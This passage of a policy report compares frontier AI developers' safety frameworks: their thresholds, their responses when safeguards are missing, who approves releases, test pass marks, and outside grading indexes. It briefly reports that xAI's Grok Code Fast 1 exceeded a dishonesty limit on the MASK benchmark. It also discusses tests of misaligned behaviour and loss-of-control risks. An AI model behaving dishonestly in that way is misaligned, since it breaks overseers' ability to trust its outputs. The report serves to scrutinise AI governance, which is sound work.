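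| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2026 | June 2026 |
| **Risk areas** | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; stealth | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber; loss of control | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; manipulation |
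| **Thresholds** | Descriptions, with figures for research | Descriptions, with figures for research | Descriptions | Descriptions, with example test scores | No published levels |
| **Internal use** | Risk Reports cover the riskier internal models | Safeguards for some High models and all Critical ones | Safety case before high-risk use of models at the research levels | Regular assessments, with summaries for authorities "as appropriate" | General duty throughout a model's life |
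| **If safeguards are missing** | Must delay only in limited cases | No release at High; development halts at Critical until OpenAI sets a standard | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable | No release at High or Critical; development of a Critical model continues only if the risk is acceptable | No development, release or use unless xAI judges the risk acceptable |
| **Competitor clause** | Part of the duty to delay | Yes | Yes | None explicit | None |
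| **Dated public goals** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Public reports** | Every three to six months, and with releases | With frontier releases | With new models, as California requires | With each closed or open release | Yearly assessment, but no promise to publish it |
| **Outside review** | Mandatory in one case; the Trust can request more | Optional; four pilots agreed | No independent audit promised | Outside experts "where appropriate" | None promised |
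| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on advice from a safety group | Unclear | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). In its favour, the company says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a Critical level, as part of ordinary development (Google DeepMind, 2025).

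xAI seems to have the strictest rule on missing safeguards. Its ban covers development as well as release, and it has no exception for competitors. But xAI alone decides what counts as acceptable and publishes no levels to judge that by. OpenAI's rule has more exceptions, yet an outsider has a better chance of showing that OpenAI broke it.

### OpenAI's missing rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it announced on 18 August. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would help revise it. Two weeks later, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it linked to the April 2025 version. Its long 18 November post on managing risk describes new procedures but doesn't seem to introduce a new framework.

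OpenAI's practice now goes further than its written policy. The company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, while the 2025 framework applies its internal safeguards only to models at certain levels. OpenAI also wrote in November that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

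Someone who reads only the framework will underestimate OpenAI's current precautions. But the company can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than a rule in its framework, and outsiders can't tell which of the new practices it regards as commitments.

It's also unclear who looks after OpenAI's framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

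### Meta: a lower trigger and a softer response

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's first framework on 7 April 2026. Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as small groups with little skill obtaining known biological weapons. It then works out scenarios that could lead to them, lists the abilities a model would need in order to contribute, and designs tests for those abilities.

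An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses nearly the same conditions.

Meta rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios, that is, be a material factor in it. A model is Critical if continued development alone could contribute that much. It is also Critical if deployment would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned setting.

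The 2026 revision made Meta's policy stricter in one way and looser in another. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, but now a model is rated High if it is a material factor. Suppose a criminal group could plan an attack either with a model's help or by hiring a scarce specialist. The model could have avoided a High rating under the old test because the group doesn't need it, but it may well be a material factor. More models should therefore trigger safeguards.

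At the same time, Meta changed the response at Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls the result "more rigorous". That description fits the trigger but not the response. Meta does list both changes plainly in a log at the end of the framework.

The rules for Critical models are also loosely drafted. In one place Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but in another it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is a clearer test. Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but sets no such condition for High models, which are less dangerous.

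#### Meta's test scores

Meta appears to be the only one of the five developers whose current framework includes pass marks for particular tests, and it calls several of them illustrative.

| Test | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each | Below 75% in every category | Meta rates the model moderate or lower for cyberattacks |
| Questions that could help someone make biological weapons | At least 80% refused or answered safely, and 40% under adversarial attack | Example of a minimum for outside deployment |
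| MASK, the honesty benchmark | At least 40% | Example of a minimum once a model can do certain tasks, such as two-hour software jobs |
| Agent Misalignment, a test of misaligned behaviour | At most 50% | Same as for MASK |

The hacking score is a cautious starting point. If the challenges are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeds on only 13% of attempts will solve 75% of the challenges within ten attempts. Meta must then put such a model through harder tests, including attacks on realistic company networks. Until it has finished those tests, Meta rates the model High and does not deploy it.

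The biological score is much less reassuring. If a model refuses 40% of requests made with a typical jailbreak, it answers the other 60%. Someone who tried three times, with independent results, would be refused every time in only about 6% of cases. In the earlier worked example, the safeguards had to deny help to 19 of 20 attackers, and a 40% success rate would stop only 8. However, one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and Meta says it may raise the requirement for more capable models.

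Meta's measure of faster AI progress is more useful to outsiders. The test is whether a model reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication. This has to happen in several fields, with at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Anyone with the published scores could check much of this, whereas METR needed confidential data to study the pace at Anthropic. But the result depends on the benchmarks, so progress will seem to slow down if researchers respond to better models by writing much harder tests.

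#### Who approves a release

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's level, and either can approve its deployment. Both must confirm changes to the framework. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, so requiring both to confirm adds only limited independence.

Meta publishes a preparedness report with each closed or open release, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. It also assesses the danger from internal use, but promises reports on those assessments only to the authorities. The framework's section on future research sets no deadlines, so Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's Roadmap there.

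### xAI: more duties and fewer numbers

xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deployment in the framework it updated on 30 December 2025. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test developed with SecureBio. It also had to stay within a 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded under an earlier version of the framework.

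xAI also listed the public benchmarks it used and the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its filters were meant to block, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies.

xAI (2026) removed both limits and the list of benchmarks from the framework that took effect on 30 June. The company now decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing a margin of safety. It refers to "risk tiers" without publishing them. The EU's Code of Practice, from which xAI takes its four risk areas, requires such tiers, so European officials may have a more precise document than the public does.

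If a new Grok model were dishonest on 60% of the MASK questions, xAI could not deploy it under the December rule. Under the June rule, xAI could argue that other evidence makes the risk acceptable, and critics would have no published limit to cite.

The newer framework is better in some respects:

- xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, including estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is.
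- It now plans for theft by insiders and state-backed attackers. In December it claimed only to be able to stop "a motivated non-state actor".
- It takes cyberattacks more seriously. In December it relied on its basic refusal policy because its models were less able than a human professional. By June it accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it described specific tests, filters and monitoring.

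The December version of xAI's framework had a section on public transparency and third-party review. It listed information xAI might publish, such as staff surveys and the share of its code that models write. The June version omits that section and doesn't explain the changes. Meta and xAI both loosened parts of their frameworks in 2026, but only Meta's readers can find out what changed without comparing two versions line by line.

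### Microsoft and the Chinese developers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) shares its name with OpenAI's compliance document. Microsoft wants to identify highly capable models before dangers emerge, without imposing the same requirements on weaker ones. This saves effort but makes the first screening very important, because Microsoft could underestimate a model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. Re-evaluating models every six months should help it catch such errors. Microsoft expects to revise the framework significantly.

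The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It does credit Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use.

Chinese companies also work under rules that make them less reliant on voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules so they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits. The reviewers still objected that deferring entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. Z.ai has not published a framework, so outsiders also have no promises to compare with what it does.

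### What the comparative studies measure

METR catalogues the policies without ranking them. It identifies nine elements that they tend to share, including when to test models, who is accountable and how the company will update the policy. It also notes exceptions, such as NVIDIA and Cohere, which put more emphasis on risks in particular fields than on catastrophes alone. A catalogue is useful for finding out whether a company addresses a subject, but it is a poor guide to quality, because a vague sentence about accountability and an independent board with a veto could both come under the same heading.

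In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management standards for AI and for industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria are much more detailed than METR's list, and a company can see from its scores which practices it lacks. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since revised their frameworks, so among the five policies in the table, the results probably still describe only OpenAI's.

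SaferAI, whose researchers carried out that study, also publishes ratings of the companies' frameworks and last updated the ratings in July 2026. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process.

The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks on the same four subjects as SaferAI, which supplied much of the underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers chose their own grades, but the two assessments are not fully independent. If SaferAI and the reviewers agree that a framework is weak, that may be partly because they asked the same questions and read the same material.

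Their shared criteria also suit a threshold-based policy better than a roadmap-based one. One of the four subjects is largely about whether a company turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger a response, but none is specifically about setting public goals and reporting whether the company met them. A good roadmap therefore has no obvious place in the scoring, although a company can still earn credit for disclosure under governance.

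#### The AI Safety Index

The institute's July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the evidence, though not all of them graded every domain. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero).

This table shows the grades for the written frameworks beside the grades for two domains that deal more with companies' conduct. "Testing" is the institute's Risk Assessment domain, which covers the tests companies have carried out. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, incidents and military use.

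| Company | Framework | Testing | Current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D− | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic received the highest framework grade, even though the institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse its February retreat from the pause promise. The reviewers also want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. They seem to have ranked it above OpenAI, whose threshold-based policy is formally stricter, because they valued the detail in Anthropic's framework and its commitments to outside review.

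The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June, so reviewers did not grade xAI's current framework or version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. xAI's D is for the version of its framework that still had numerical limits, and a panel that values measurable thresholds might give the new one a lower grade. The reviewers also gave their grades before the Hugging Face breach and before METR started working inside Anthropic.

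Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, which gave reviewers more evidence about them than about the other four. A company's grade for information sharing also takes into account whether it answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A reader who opposes that prohibition would reasonably discount the endorsement indicator.

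### Separating promises from conduct

The METR and SaferAI studies cover what companies wrote, so they can show that a policy lacks a clear limit but not whether staff respected one. The index covers both what companies wrote and what they did. Its domain grades are more informative than its overall scores because readers can consider each domain separately.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for testing, although their frameworks earned three different grades. OpenAI was slightly ahead because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. The quality of these three companies' policies is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly they test.

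xAI and Z.ai show an even bigger difference. xAI had a framework and Z.ai did not, which may explain why xAI got the better grade for that domain. Yet Z.ai received a C− for current harms and xAI an F. The institute adds that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation and not its own leadership on safety, so its better grade may say more about the rules it works under than about its intentions.

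Even the framework grades may partly reflect conduct. The institute wrote that no procedure at xAI connected a breached threshold to a deployment decision. xAI's December framework did make its two limits conditions for deployment, but it lacked a step to enforce them, such as naming an official who had to check the scores and could block a release. A reader could give xAI credit for the rule based on the text alone, but the company's record with Grok Code Fast 1 would count against it.

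Judging three things separately would avoid this confusion: whether the policy would keep risk low if the company followed it, whether outsiders could detect a breach, and whether the company has complied so far. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex would then count against it mainly on detection, because the dispute was about ambiguous wording. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 would count against it on compliance, because the limit was clear. Anthropic's missing classifiers would also count against it on compliance.

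### How weights decide a ranking

To combine such judgements into one score, a reviewer must decide how much each should matter. Suppose a reviewer rates two invented frameworks from 0 to 4 on three qualities. Framework A has precise thresholds, but its developer publishes little and has almost no outside review. Framework B has vague thresholds, but its developer publishes a lot and lets outsiders examine its claims.

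| | Specificity | Disclosure | Outside review | Equal weights | 70% specificity, 15% each for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | **3.10** |
| Framework B | 1 | 4 | 3 | **2.67** | 1.75 |

If the three qualities are weighted equally, B leads comfortably. If specificity counts for 70%, A leads by a wider margin, even though the policies are the same. A overtakes B when specificity counts for about 45% and the other two qualities share the rest equally.

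Averaging reviewers' scores can hide their disagreement. If two reviewers use equal weights and a third uses the 70% weighting, A averages 2.37 and B averages 2.36. Every reviewer has a clear favourite, but readers who see only the averages would conclude that the panel thinks the frameworks are about equally good. In the real index, reviewers choose their own weights within each domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also only 0.01 points apart, and readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed about them.

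An average also lets a strength offset a dangerous weakness. If a company publishes excellent reports about a model but releases it without adequate safeguards, the reports don't protect anyone from the model. A reviewer could instead rate each framework by its lowest score, and A and B would then tie at 1. This is harsh, but it makes sense where one missing protection is enough to cause a catastrophe.

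Threshold-based policies tend to resemble Framework A, and roadmap-based policies tend to resemble Framework B. A ranking that puts one type first may therefore mostly reflect which qualities the reviewers value. Reviewers should publish their scores for each quality, explain the weights they used, and show how much those weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

Readers can then choose weights to suit their purpose. A regulator that wants to penalise a company for releasing a dangerous model needs precise limits and would probably prefer A. An outside researcher trying to find out how dangerous the company's existing models are would learn much more from B.
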